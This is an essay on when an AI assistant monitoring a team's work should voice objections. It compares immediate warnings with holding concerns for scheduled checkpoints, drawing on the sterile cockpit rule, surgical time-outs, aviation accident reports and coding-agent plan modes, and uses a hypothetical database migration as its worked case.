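# When an AI should raise an objection: the sterile cockpit rule, briefings and surgical time-outs as models

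## What the sterile cockpit rule, the briefing and the time-out require

The sterile cockpit rule bars flight crews from non-essential talk and activity during critical phases of flight. A critical phase is a period of work when divided attention is especially dangerous. Under the US rule, the critical phases are taxi, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. A briefing is a short, structured talk, usually held before work starts, about the plan, the expected problems and who does what. A time-out is a pause just before the first incision, when a surgical team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure and states its concerns. Briefings and time-outs are both checkpoints, which are moments fixed in advance when work stops and someone invites concerns.

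First officers and nurses who notice something wrong have to decide whether to speak at once or wait for a better moment. An AI system that can read a team's messages and post its own faces the same decision, so practices developed for people are relevant to it. The exact wording of the sterile cockpit rule, the briefing and the time-out matters because they require less silence than their reputation suggests.

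### The quiet period in the cockpit

The US rule appears in Title 14 of the federal regulations, in section 121.542 for airlines and section 135.100 for air taxis and charter operators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued both sections, in identical words, in a January 1981 final rule, *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981), and they took effect that May. During a critical phase of flight, an airline may not require crew members to perform any duty that isn't needed to operate the aircraft safely, and crew members may not perform one. This rules out radioing for galley supplies, making announcements about the view and filling out payroll forms. Crew members also may not do anything that could distract a pilot from flying, and the captain may not let them. That ban covers eating meals, non-essential conversation, non-essential calls between cabin and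 cockpit, and reading material unrelated to the flight.

In 2014 the FAA added a paragraph on personal phones and laptops, which applies for the whole flight and has its own exception for emergency and safety-related messages. The rest of the 1981 text was unchanged as of August 2026, according to *Flight crewmember duties* (1981) in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

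Under the sterile cockpit rule, whether a remark is allowed depends on its purpose. The FAA defined extraneous conversation as dialogue unrelated to the safe operation of the aircraft, and gave politics and the passing scenery as examples. Pilots still read checklists, answer controllers and call out altitudes while the rule applies, and a pilot who fails to make a required call also breaks procedure.

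Both faults occurred on Eastern Air Lines Flight 212, one of the accidents the FAA cited to support the rule. On the morning of 11 September 1974, the flight, a DC-9 with 82 people aboard, was approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, in patchy, dense ground fog. The first officer was flying, and the captain was handling the radio and the checklists. *Aircraft Accident Report: Eastern Air Lines, Inc.* (1975), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account and presents the cockpit voice recording alongside the flight data.

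The pilots chatted through much of the descent about matters unrelated to the flight. Starting at 7:32:13, they spent 35 seconds and 12 remarks discussing whether a tower they could see was the one at Carowinds, an amusement park. Meanwhile the aircraft sank through 1,800 feet, the altitude it should have held until it passed Ross Intersection, the last navigational fix before the runway. At 7:32:41 the terrain warning sounded, a steady tone that meant the ground was no more than 1,000 feet below. One of the pilots silenced it, and a few seconds later the captain was still talking about Carowinds. They crossed Ross 450 feet too low and at 168 knots, when the procedure called for about 122. The captain then missed the altitude calls at the fix, at 500 feet above the airfield, and at 100 feet above the lowest height to which the crew could descend without seeing the runway. The aircraft struck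 trees and a cornfield 3.3 miles short of the runway. Seventy-one people died within a week of the crash, and another passenger died after 29 days.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's lack of altitude awareness due to poor cockpit discipline. It listed the conversation as a symptom of a lax atmosphere, which in its view contributed to the accident. It could not determine why both pilots lost track of their altitude. One possibility, which it admitted was speculative, involved the altimeters. The captain had given the crossing altitude at Ross as 1,800 feet above sea level, but the main altimeters on both sides showed height above the airfield, so the correct reading was 1,074 feet.

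The terrain warning may be the most instructive detail for anyone designing a machine that raises objections. The device worked, but the crew ignored it. Testimony at the hearing suggested to the NTSB that many pilots regarded the signal as more of a nuisance than a warning. One engineering remedy for nuisance warnings is alert inhibition, which suppresses certain cockpit warnings during certain phases of flight. This is separate from the sterile cockpit rule, which governs what people do.

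To look beyond a few crashes, the FAA used the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a collection of incident reports that it ran with NASA. It reviewed 475 examples of cockpit distraction from July 1976 to March 1980. The largest group, 209, was listed under altitude alerts, but the figures do not show whether the alerts distracted the crews or distracted crews missed the alerts. The FAA also read reports about paperwork, flight attendants and extraneous conversation, but published no count of those. When a commenter asked whether the sample was random, the FAA replied with the number of examples and the dates they covered. The reports were decent evidence that distraction comes before many errors, but they could not show how often cockpit talk does no harm, because people don't report uneventful conversations.

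### Where the quiet begins, and what may break it

The 10,000-foot line was a compromise. The FAA first proposed to treat every phase of flight except cruise as critical. Operators of short flights objected that they hardly reach cruise, and another commenter argued that conversation keeps pilots alert. The FAA accepted the first point, found considerable merit in the second, and exempted climb and descent above 10,000 feet.

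Altitude is only a stand-in for workload, and sometimes a poor one. In *The Sterile Cockpit*, Sumwalt (1993) reviewed 63 ASRS reports that analysts had already linked to the rule. One came from a pilot flying to Denver, where the airfield is so high that waiting until 10,000 feet to stop talking was too late. Another came from a commuter pilot who cruised at 8,000 feet and had got used to talking there. Airlines can set a different threshold. *Sterile Flight Deck*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, mentions some operators that keep the cockpit quiet up to 18,000 feet and others that begin at the checklist before descent.

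Deciding which messages should wait is harder. Flight attendants who entered or called the cockpit figured in almost a quarter of Sumwalt's reports, and some of them had sensible reasons. Sumwalt quotes a captain whose flight attendant came in during the approach to ask about the arrival gate, because a passenger with a wheelchair had a connection to make. The question was part of the flight attendant's job, but it could have waited. After the interruption, the captain lined up with the wrong runway and saw another jet about 100 feet away.

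The FAA faced this difficulty in 1981, when a commenter asked whether a flight attendant could enter the cockpit to report an illness or broken galley equipment. The FAA answered that a flight attendant could report a serious illness or disturbance, but not a broken film projector or coffee maker. For cases in between, it said the decision "must be tempered by good judgment". That leaves the decision to the flight attendant, who often cannot see how busy the pilots are.

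The authorities also disagree on how serious a matter has to be. The FAA counts talk as extraneous only if it is unrelated to safe operation. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) definition, which SKYbrary reproduces, nobody should disturb the crew "except for matters critical to the safe operation of the aircraft". Sumwalt advises captains to ask cabin crew to call only for reasons of great urgency. A faint smell of burning in the galley clearly relates to safety, but the flight attendant does not yet know whether it is critical or urgent, and some cabin crews have kept quiet when in such doubt.

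### The briefing

A crew can settle some of this before departure. In an ordinary pre-flight briefing, the captain covers the route, the weather, any defects in the aircraft, who will fly and who will monitor, and what the crew will do if something fails on takeoff. Sumwalt advises captains to cover the sterile cockpit rule too, telling the cabin crew that it matters, what would justify a call, and how to tell whether the aircraft is above or below 10,000 feet. Some airlines signal when the aircraft crosses that altitude with an announcement or an interphone call, which distracts one pilot from flying at a bad time. Others have installed a light that the pilots switch on and off.

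Pilots also give shorter briefings repeatedly during a flight, but giving a briefing does not ensure that anyone checks what it contains. The captain of Flight 212 gave one in a few words when he told the first officer the distance and altitude for Ross Intersection. If the NTSB's guess about the altimeters was right, that briefing contained the error that the first officer then acted on.

### The three pauses of the surgical checklist

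Surgery adopted the briefing later, with aviation as one of its models. *Guidelines for Safe Surgery* (World Health Organization [WHO], 2009) describes operating teams in which surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses share a room but work largely separately, with a steep hierarchy that makes people reluctant to speak across ranks. It cites an observational study that found communication failures in about 30% of exchanges between team members, and a third of those failures put patients at risk. WHO responded with a one-page checklist for three pauses, and it credits the checklist with large falls in complications and deaths at eight pilot hospitals.

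The first edition, WHO's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2008), named the pauses sign in, time out and sign out. The 2009 revision labels each pause by when it happens, such as "before skin incision", but the older names are still used, for instance in Salisbury NHS's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2022), an English hospital's local version.

One person runs all three pauses. The checklist's implementation manual (WHO, 2009) suggests a circulating nurse, though any clinician in the operation can do it. This coordinator asks the questions aloud and can stop the team from starting the next phase until it has dealt with each item. The manual acknowledges that this power may irritate colleagues. Each pause should take no more than a minute.

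The sign in takes place before the anaesthetic, with at least the nurse and the anaesthetist present. The patient confirms their identity, the site, the procedure and their consent. The coordinator checks that the surgeon has marked the site where that applies, that the anaesthetist has checked the machine and the drugs, and that a pulse oximeter (the clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is on the patient and working. The coordinator then asks whether the patient has a known allergy, whether they have a difficult airway or might inhale stomach contents, and whether they might lose more than half a litre of blood.

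The time-out comes after the anaesthetic has taken effect and before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives a name and a role, unless the team has already worked together that day. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm aloud the patient, the operation and where the incision will go. Each profession then answers its own questions about what might go wrong. The coordinator then asks whether the patient has had preventive antibiotics within the past 60 minutes and whether the essential scans are on display.

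| Who answers | What the coordinator asks | What the answer should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Which steps are critical or out of the ordinary, how long the case will take, how much blood loss to expect | Any step that could cause rapid bleeding or other serious injury; special equipment or implants |
| Anaesthetist | Whether there are any concerns specific to this patient | Plans for resuscitation and blood products; heart disease, lung disease and other complications |
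| Nursing team | Whether sterility is confirmed, and whether there are equipment issues or any concerns | Results of the sterility indicators; equipment problems; safety concerns that the others have not raised |

The anaesthetist and the nurses are asked about "concerns", while the surgeon is asked about the plan. No item invites the whole room to object or tells people to speak up later if they see something wrong. WHO encourages local additions, and some hospitals add a line to that effect in their own versions.

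Each profession on the surgical team must answer, even if it has nothing to report. An anaesthetist who sees no problem should say so, and WHO supplies the wording: "I have no special concern regarding this case." Silence therefore does not count as agreement. The answers also affect what the team does next. If nobody has given the antibiotics, the team gives them before the incision. If an essential scan is missing, the surgeon decides whether to proceed without it.

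The sign out comes before the patient leaves the room. The nurse confirms the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the name of the procedure, which may have changed during the operation. The nurse also reads the specimen labels aloud and raises any equipment faults. Then all three professions review their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

### Two different jobs

The sterile cockpit rule and the checkpoints solve different problems. The rule removes irrelevant talk from a busy stretch of work but gives nobody a turn to raise a doubt. In one of Sumwalt's reports, a first officer described a captain who had talked incessantly through an approach in snow, after which the crew believed they had landed without clearance. The first officer admitted that neither junior crew member had been willing to ask the captain "to please shut up", even though the rule prohibited such talk.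 A time-out addresses that reluctance by giving junior people a turn to speak, but it does nothing about idle conversation once the operation has begun.

Neither practice requires a safety objection to wait. The aviation rule exempts whatever safe operation requires, and the FAA said explicitly that a flight attendant with serious news may enter the cockpit. In surgery, WHO's guidelines call for each team member to act on concerns about the safety of the patient or the operation, and do not limit this duty to the pauses. There may still be good reasons outside these rules to hold an objection for a few minutes, such as the state of the listener or the odds that the warning is false.

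### The question for an AI

An interjection here is anything an AI contributes without being asked. An objection is an interjection in which the AI says that something is wrong or about to go wrong. One invented case serves as the example throughout.

A lead, an engineer, an analyst and a support manager are moving a company's customer database to new servers on a Saturday night. An AI assistant reads their shared channel, including the logs that appear there, and can post messages to all four. Their briefing was a plan review on Friday. Copying begins at 22:00, with the service closed to customers. From 22:30 to 22:50 the engineer merges by hand the records that the script could not match. This is a critical phase because a slip would corrupt the new copy. At 23:00 the lead holds a go/no-go check, much like a time-out, and asks each of the other three people whether to proceed. The engineer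 then deletes the old database. Nobody can undo the deletion, and afterwards the backup is the only protection if the new copy is faulty. Deletion and final tests take 20 minutes, and the service is due to reopen at midnight.

At 22:40 the AI notices in a log that the backup has the name and roughly the size of a test database. The team may have backed up the wrong database, or the file may be a good backup that was compressed and mislabelled. A fresh backup would take 45 minutes and could run while the other work continues.

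If the AI posts immediately, it interrupts the engineer's merge, but the team can make a new backup and still finish by 23:45. There is a breakpoint at 22:50, a natural gap between two subtasks when attention is easier to shift. If the AI objects then, the team can finish at 23:55. If it waits for the go/no-go check, the service reopens five minutes late. These differences are part of the cost of delay, the extra harm expected if someone raises a problem later rather than now. Until 23:00, that harm is a delay of minutes, provided the AI does object at the check. After the deletion, it could be the loss of the whole customer database.

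The AI could also use bounded deferral, which means holding a message for a better moment, but only up to a fixed limit. For example, it could post when the engineer finishes the merge or at 22:55, whichever comes first. Nobody settled any of this at Friday's review, and the lead does not plan to ask the AI anything at the 23:00 checkpoint, so the AI will have to interject even if it waits until then. If the AI had opened that log at 23:05, when the check was over and the engineer was about to delete, it would have had no checkpoint to wait for.

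## The case for holding objections until a checkpoint

On this view, an AI that notices a problem in the middle of a team's work should note it, keep watching, and raise it at the next checkpoint. In the database migration, the assistant that sees the suspicious backup at 22:40 would wait until the lead opens the go/no-go check at 23:00 to mention it. If the backup is bad, the service reopens five minutes late. Defenders of checkpoints think the benefits to the team outweigh that delay.

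### Everyone is listening, and someone has asked

If the AI posts its objection at 22:40, some of the four people it can reach may not read it or understand it. The engineer is merging records by hand, the lead may be on the phone, and the support manager may not know what a normal backup looks like. At 23:00 the engineer and the lead are in the same conversation and have stopped other work. The engineer can open the file to find out what it is, the lead can postpone the deletion, and they might settle the matter in two minutes.

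At a checkpoint, the lead has also asked a question, and answering it is easier than interrupting. Interrupting implies that the message matters more than the listener's work, and often that the listener has missed something. People low in a hierarchy hesitate to imply this, and Berlinger and Dietz (2016), in *Time-out*, explain the surgical pause partly as a response to the lack of "a defined opportunity to speak up".

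An AI presumably has no career to protect, so checkpoints mostly benefit the people listening to it. A team that asks for concerns has set aside time to hear them, and a false alarm takes up a minute of a meeting they would have held anyway. If the AI keeps interrupting people's work with false alarms, someone will probably mute it, much as the crew of Flight 212 silenced a terrain warning that many pilots of the time considered a nuisance.

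A direct question also makes the AI's silence easier to interpret. If the AI is silent at 22:45, it may have found nothing, or it may have stopped reading the logs an hour earlier. If it answers "no concerns" at 23:00, the team has a statement to compare with the logs later.

### Time to sort the concerns

Suppose that by 23:00 the assistant has noticed five possible problems: the backup, a failed test, a slow index, a bounced email to customers and 14 merged records with mismatched postcodes. If it posts each one as it comes up, it interrupts the team five times, in the order the problems appeared in the logs. If it waits, it can put the backup first and leave out the test, which passed on a second run. It may also learn something that changes its objection. For example, if the engineer mentioned at 22:52 that the backup file is compressed, the assistant would only need to suggest renaming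 it.

An AI's early suspicions may often have innocent explanations of this kind. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude often has limited context. It may not know the legitimate reason for something that looks suspicious, or whether other people are already aware of it. Anthropic gives these as reasons against drastic action on Claude's own initiative, such as alerting the authorities to a suspected fraud. They are weaker reasons for delaying a remark, since speaking up is the easiest way for an AI to find out that someone already knows.

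People may also read an AI's messages more closely when there are fewer of them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands, and in its manual setting it asks the user's permission before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Permission requests also differ from objections, which come with a reason to say no. Still, someone who has just approved forty harmless requests is badly prepared to catch a harmful one, and an AI that raises every doubt as it arises could make its team similarly inattentive.

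### Undisturbed work in between

The engineer can close the channel and merge records for twenty minutes if they know the assistant will hold all messages until 23:00. If it might post at any time, they have to keep checking the channel, even on a night when no message comes. So part of the benefit comes from the schedule, and an AI that rarely posted but had no schedule would not provide it.

Sumwalt describes a useful message sent at a bad time. An airline captain called the company's maintenance staff about a minor cabin fault while controllers were directing the flight through busy airspace. The call took the captain off the controllers' frequency and overloaded the first officer, and the crew missed several calls and lost their place in the landing sequence. Maintenance staff could presumably have dealt with the fault just as well if the captain had reported it at the gate. Altitude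 deviations accounted for 48% of the problems in Sumwalt's 63 reports, and distractions with no specific consequence for only 14%, although crews have less reason to report a distraction that led to nothing. Experiments can measure how much an interruption disrupts people at a desk and how much waiting for a breakpoint reduces that disruption.

### Why halfway is a bad place to stop

Stopping a task partway through can leave things worse than finishing it or never starting. If the engineer abandons the merge at 22:40 to look into the backup, the new database will hold a mix of merged and unmerged records, and someone will have to work out where the merge stopped. No repair would have been needed if someone had raised the same doubt before copying began at 22:00.

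Anthropic applies this reasoning to Claude in the constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic writes there that a surgeon with concerns about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through. Claude, likewise, "should ideally raise concerns before undertaking a task rather than abandoning it midway", because an incomplete action can sometimes do more harm than either finishing or not starting. Anthropic also prefers that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to proceed rather than intervene unilaterally. It calls the constitution a crucial part of how it trains its models, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

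This guidance supports checkpoints less directly than the surgical comparison might suggest. Anthropic is writing about Claude walking away from a task it is performing itself. The migration assistant isn't doing the merge, and a message about the backup stops the merge only if the engineer decides to stop. The passage also leaves open what Claude should do when the first sign of trouble appears halfway through. It is a good reason to hold a checkpoint at the start and look hard for problems there, but it is a reason for silence afterwards only to the extent that a remark is likely to make someone drop the work at a bad point.

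Berlinger and Dietz reach a similar conclusion about timing in surgery. With experience, trainees become more confident about challenging their superiors in a life-threatening crisis. Berlinger and Dietz think a crisis is too late to object, because the unsafe conditions may have caused it. They want hospitals to train and support residents and nurses to object before the procedure starts.

### Plan approval in coding agents

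Several companies have given their coding agents a checkpoint before the work starts, usually called "plan mode". After the user describes a task, the agent explores the existing code without editing it and drafts a plan. The user can approve the plan, ask for changes or stop there, and the agent starts editing only after approval.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the Claude Code software blocks edits until the user approves a plan, so the pause does not depend on the model's own behavior. The agent can still read files and, in some setups, run commands that a second model has cleared. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends the step for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and recommends skipping it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode unprompted when a task looks ambiguous. JetBrains, which makes programming tools,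 lets users of its agent Junie revise a plan as many times as they like before confirming it, or save it and end the session. Its reason is that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that doesn't match what the user wanted.

Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes the agent closest to the migration example. Snowflake runs cloud databases, and its agent can change or delete the data in them. In the default mode, the agent starts work as soon as it receives a task. In plan mode, it can read, search documentation and ask clarifying questions, but it can't modify files or run destructive commands. If an agent like this had planned the Saturday migration, the plan should have included deleting the old database as a step, and a reviewer could have asked how anyone would know the backup was good.

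Plan approval gives a person the chance to object to an AI's proposal. An AI that doubts a task people have proposed, as in the migration, can use the same pause to ask questions or write the risk into the plan. Once the plan is approved, the agent may work alone for a long time. A training course from Anthropic describes engineers approving a plan and Claude then making each change without a further prompt. Anthropic expects this to become the default for routine work, where the specification is tight, little can go wrong and tests already cover the code. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes plan documents that let users verify the approach of its coding agent, Codex, before a long run begins. A very similar document has enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

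Many companies offer plan approval, which suggests that developers find the step practical but does not show how many bad plans reviewers catch. A seven-hour run also leaves plenty of time for problems that nobody could have seen in the plan.

### Agreeing in advance what may interrupt

A team can hold objections until a checkpoint and still allow for emergencies by agreeing on the exceptions in its briefing. Sumwalt, for example, recommends asking cabin crew before departure to call only for reasons of great urgency. This request holds back ordinary messages while making clear that the captain wants to hear urgent ones.

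"Great urgency" is vague. A flight attendant who notices a faint burning smell may not know whether it qualifies. A team working with an AI can be more exact by writing the exceptions into the AI's instructions. At Friday's review, the lead could have told the assistant to interrupt the merge only if the script began overwriting merged records or the service accidentally reopened to customers. In either case the assistant would message the engineer directly, and it would bring everything else to the 23:00 check. Its concern about the suspicious backup can wait until then, since nobody will delete anything before the check.

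The lead would also need to tell the assistant to object before the deletion even if the team runs late and skips the check. Otherwise the assistant could keep holding its objection for a meeting that never takes place.

### What a checkpoint needs in order to work

A scheduled pause is useful only if it comes before the step that can't be undone. Someone present must also ask a real question, someone must be able to judge the concern, and someone must have the power to act on it, including by halting the work.

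The 23:00 check comes before the deletion, but too late for the team to replace a bad backup and still reopen by midnight. With customers waiting, the lead may be tempted to assume the file is fine. If the lead held the check at 22:50, right after the merge, the team could make a new backup and reopen on time. A checkpoint should therefore leave time for the most likely repair.

The right people attend, but the lead doesn't plan to ask the AI anything. Adding a question for it to the checklist would take seconds, though the wording matters. Berlinger and Dietz point out that checklists are sets of memory prompts and don't by themselves help a team discuss anything not on the list. An AI that has seen a completed file with the wrong name might answer yes to "Is the backup complete?" It is more likely to mention the name if asked, "What have you seen tonight that could make the deletion unsafe?"

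Berlinger and Dietz describe a programme in Michigan that reduced infections from central lines, the catheters that deliver drugs into large veins, in intensive care. The programme used checklists, but the researchers who studied it also credited other changes, including hospitals giving nurses the authority to halt unsafe procedures. The migration assistant could do without a veto if the lead had to deal with its concern before the engineer could delete anything, much as the coordinator of the WHO checklist holds the surgical team until it has dealt with each item.

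A checkpoint doesn't help if the people in charge treat it as a formality. Nurses and residents may stop raising concerns if senior surgeons don't take them seriously, and staff who consider a checklist a waste of time find ways around it, such as skipping steps. Studies of time-outs have found both benefits and failures of this kind. An AI would probably keep answering no matter how often the lead ignored it, but its answers are of little use if the lead has stopped reading them.

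### Problems that appear after the last checkpoint

The main objection to this position is that an AI will notice some problems only after the last checkpoint. If it first opens the backup log at 23:05 and finds a problem, the check is already finished and the engineer is about to delete the old database. An AI that had to wait for the next checkpoint could not warn the engineer before the deletion.

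A defender can reply that the team should add checkpoints during the work, based on the risk of each step as well as the time. One model is the StOP? briefing in surgery, a short pause during an operation in which the surgeon reports on progress and invites questions. Claude Code can also stop before certain actions. Anthropic explains that users can write a rule that makes it ask before a particular command, such as one that sends code to a shared repository. It also never automatically approves commands that delete certain critical locations, even in the mode that skips almost every other check. In the migration, the engineer could announce the deletion in the channel just before starting it and wait for the assistant's answer. That would take a few seconds and catch the problem found at 23:05.

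If the AI found a problem at 23:08, with the deletion under way, part of the old database might still be there to save, but the next planned pause might not come until the end of the final tests. The team could split the deletion into batches and pause after each one, but the more often it pauses, the more likely people are to approve the prompts without reading them. A better remedy is to agree on another exception at the briefing, under which the AI interrupts at once whenever waiting would allow irreversible harm. The team would then be relying on the AI's judgment to recognise such cases, as well as on the schedule.

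## The case for speaking as soon as a problem is noticed

A team that holds objections for checkpoints may still let its AI interrupt when waiting would allow irreversible harm. People who favour immediate objections think the AI should report any problem as soon as it notices it, even during a critical phase, and let the people in charge decide whether it can wait. In the database migration, the assistant would post about the suspicious backup at 22:40, while the engineer is still merging records.

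### Early warnings leave time to check

An objection rarely settles anything until someone has read it, decided whether to believe it and looked into it. Cross (2012), in *Sources of Friction*, asked airline pilots to imagine that they had shut down an engine because of a fire, and that a flight attendant then reported fire on the other one. Only 16% would have acted on that report alone, and the rest would have asked for more confirmation first. The scenario came from a 1989 crash in England, in which the pilots of a British Midland Boeing 737 had shut down the healthy engine and nobody in the cabin told them about the signs of fire on the other one.

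Pilots can be slow to believe even repeated reports. On an American Airlines flight into Nashville in 1988, flight attendants reported smoke and fumes about five minutes before landing. Heat from a chemical reaction in the hold then softened part of the cabin floor. According to Cross, the captain remained sceptical and ordered an evacuation only after an off-duty first officer described smoke and heat coming through the floor.

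The migration team would also need time to check, and posting immediately gives the lead 20 minutes to do so before the go/no-go check.

Until the AI posts its concern, nobody else knows about it. If its session crashes at 22:55, the team loses the warning. The AI could also read logs for another 20 minutes and still not know whether the backup is good, while the engineer might know at once.

### What pilots call out

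Pilots already have a practice of objecting immediately, and they rely on it most in the critical phases of flight. While one pilot flies, the other monitors the instruments. If the speed, altitude or rate of descent strays too far from the target, the monitoring pilot calls it out, usually in a word or two such as "speed" or "sink rate", and the flying pilot acknowledges the call and corrects the error. Close to the ground, a deviation can lead to a crash in seconds, so the monitoring pilot can't wait until the next briefing to mention it.

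The sterile cockpit rule never applied to these calls, or to the routine altitude calls that pilots make whether or not anything is wrong. Any of the calls the captain of Flight 212 failed to make might have prompted one of the pilots to check the altimeter again.

Callouts take little of the listener's attention because they are short, both pilots know the words in advance, and the flying pilot knows how to respond. The monitoring pilot doesn't have to decide whether a deviation is important enough to mention, because the airline has already set the limits. A callout is also about the aircraft, not the other pilot's competence.

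An AI could copy much of this. At 22:40 the assistant might post, "The backup has the name and size of a test database. Please check before deletion." The engineer could read that in a few seconds and return to the merge. A three-paragraph analysis of the log would take far longer to read and might not make the problem clearer.

The team could also set limits for the AI to monitor, such as a minimum size for the backup file. But a compressed backup might fall below the limit and cause a false alarm, and the AI will notice some problems nobody set a limit for. Callouts are a good model for reporting a number that is out of range, but a weaker one for reporting a suspicion, which the listener has to interpret before acting.

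### Snow on the wings at Dryden

On 10 March 1989, Air Ontario Flight 1363, a Fokker F-28 jet with 69 people aboard, crashed just after taking off from Dryden, Ontario, in a snowstorm. Twenty-four people died. Virgil Moshansky, who led the public inquiry, attributed the crash to snow and ice on the wings. Several people in the cabin had seen snow building up on the wings before takeoff, but none of them told the pilots.

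*Final Report* (Moshansky, 1992) describes how a police constable, Dennis Swift, asked the two flight attendants when the crew would de-ice the aircraft. Katherine Say, the senior of the two, answered that it had automatic de-icers, but it had nothing that could clear the wings on the ground. Her colleague, Sonia Hartwick, could see that the snow was wet and sticky and doubted that it would blow off. The exchange made Hartwick uncomfortable, but she didn't go to the cockpit.

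Hartwick survived, and she gave the inquiry several reasons for her silence. She respected the captain and assumed he knew about the snow, since it was falling all over Dryden. She also didn't want to overrule Say, who had ten years' experience. On earlier flights she had reported what looked like a loose rivet and some oil on a wing, and the pilots' lack of interest had made her feel stupid. She said pilots and flight attendants got on well as friends, but "we work as two crews."

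She also knew that in December 1987 another Air Ontario flight attendant had told a captain about snow on the aircraft, and he had told her to take her seat. After takeoff the aircraft vibrated so violently that the crew had to make an emergency landing. The captain testified that he remembered no such conversation, but Moshansky believed the flight attendant. By the time of the Dryden crash, the same captain was running the airline's F-28 programme. Air Ontario also taught new flight attendants to have confidence in the pilots, according to the manager responsible for their training.

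Two off-duty airline captains travelling as passengers also said nothing. One thought the aircraft was taxiing to a separate de-icing area, as jets at his own airline often did. The other, David Berezuk, expected it to turn back to the ramp. He knew that a captain can abandon a departure at any point before applying power, so he kept waiting for that decision. The aircraft was already rolling down the runway when he realised that the crew weren't going to de-ice. Berezuk also told the inquiry that he had trusted the pilots out of professional respect, and that he knew of no written procedure for raising a concern as a passenger.

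Moshansky discussed the sterile cockpit rule under remedies, as a reason to limit unnecessary visits to the cockpit, and did not include it among the causes of the Dryden accident. In the same discussion, he cited two US accidents in which crews had chatted with a flight attendant before takeoff and then failed to extend the flaps. The Dryden accident is therefore evidence about hierarchy, training and misplaced trust, but offers little evidence about quiet periods.

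The pilots may also have known already what a warning would have told them. According to an analysis commissioned by the inquiry and quoted by Cross, it is hard to imagine that they were unaware of snow on the wings. Moshansky nevertheless thought the captain would probably have reconsidered if he had heard that another professional pilot was worried. An objection can be useful even when the listener knows the facts, because it shows that someone else has drawn a different conclusion from them.

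Moshansky wanted Canada to make some of these objections compulsory. In winter weather, the senior flight attendant would have to report any crew or passenger concern about the wings at any time before the takeoff roll, unless the captain had already announced de-icing. Under that regulation, Say would have had to pass on Swift's question whether or not she thought it was worth raising.

David Adams, one of the inquiry's investigators, was flying out of Thunder Bay shortly after working at the crash site when he saw about half an inch of wet snow on his airliner's wings. He hesitated too, but then asked a flight attendant to find out from the captain when they would de-ice. About a minute and a half later, the crew announced a delay for de-icing.

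Some of the reasons people stayed silent at Dryden, such as Hartwick's memory of feeling stupid, presumably wouldn't apply to an AI. The migration assistant could still assume, as Swift, Hartwick and both captains did, that the professionals already know. The engineer made the backup, so the assistant might reason that the engineer must have seen the file's name.

### How quiet periods suppress warnings

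On 5 September 1995, a Northwest Airlines DC-10 bound for Frankfurt landed by mistake in Brussels, about 200 miles away. *More Than A Door* (Cross, 2011) retells the story from a *Washington Post* report published that October. Moving maps in the cabin showed passengers and crew the aircraft's position, and some of the flight attendants wondered whether it had been hijacked, but they didn't call the pilots. Once it was clear that the aircraft was about to land at the wrong airport, the sterile cockpit rule made them reluctant to call.

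The sterile cockpit rule can explain only the end of that silence, because it didn't apply while the aircraft was cruising. The change of route had already disturbed the flight attendants before the landing. Even once the rule applied, it would surely have permitted a call about landing at the wrong airport. The flight attendants seem to have been hesitant already, and the rule gave them one more reason to stay quiet.

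A case from Chicago two months earlier fits the pattern more closely. Soon after an ATR 72 took off, a flight attendant heard air coming through the rear door. She didn't call the pilots because of the sterile cockpit rule, and the door came off when the aircraft was a few hundred feet up. When investigators asked what would have justified a call, she mentioned a fire or a problem passenger.

Her answer is a warning for teams that plan to give an AI a list of permitted interruptions. Fires and disruptive passengers belong on such a list, but nobody had thought to include a strange noise from a door. Similarly, a lead who allows interruptions only for overwritten records and an accidental reopening would leave out a backup with the wrong name.

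In *Evaluation of Cabin Crew Technical Knowledge*, Dunbar, Chute and Jordan put almost the same situation to 177 flight attendants at two US airlines. One minute after takeoff, they hear an unusual whistling, apparently from near an exit door. Only half said they would call the flight deck immediately. The participants were volunteers answering a quiz and might respond differently to a real noise, but the flight attendant in Chicago did what many of them said they would do.

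Cabin crew can also notice faults that the cockpit instruments don't show. In a separate survey by Dunbar and colleagues, 62% of pilots said a flight attendant had at some point given them important safety information about the aircraft. A flight attendant told one pilot that an engine was hanging loose from the wing while every cockpit indication was normal.

### Shall we tell the pilots?

Rebecca Chute, a former flight attendant, and the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed pilots and flight attendants at two US airlines to measure how far the two crews disagreed about what to report. They sent out 800 questionnaires and received 302 back, from 177 pilots and 125 flight attendants (Chute and Wiener, 1994, *Cockpit and Cabin Crews*). Because only 38% replied, the results may overrepresent people with grievances about the other crew.

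Chute and Wiener (1996) present the results on reporting in *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, subtitled "Shall We Tell the Pilots?" The questionnaire contained six scenarios designed by Alaska Airlines. Pilots could say that they wanted to know immediately, even during the sterile period; that they wanted to know, but only outside it; or that they didn't need to know. Flight attendants chose among matching answers and could also leave the matter to the lead flight attendant.

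In one scenario, a flight attendant notices three minutes before departure that the caterers have left no milk on board. Sixty-four percent of the pilots wanted to hear about it, including 24% who wanted to know even during the sterile period. Only 8% of the flight attendants would have told them at all.

The gap is large, but the flight attendants' answers were reasonable, because the rule bars such calls during the sterile period. The 24% were inviting their colleagues to break it. Milk isn't a safety matter, and Chute and Wiener give figures for only this one of the six scenarios. Their survey shows that flight attendants told pilots less than pilots wanted to know, but not how often they would have withheld something dangerous.

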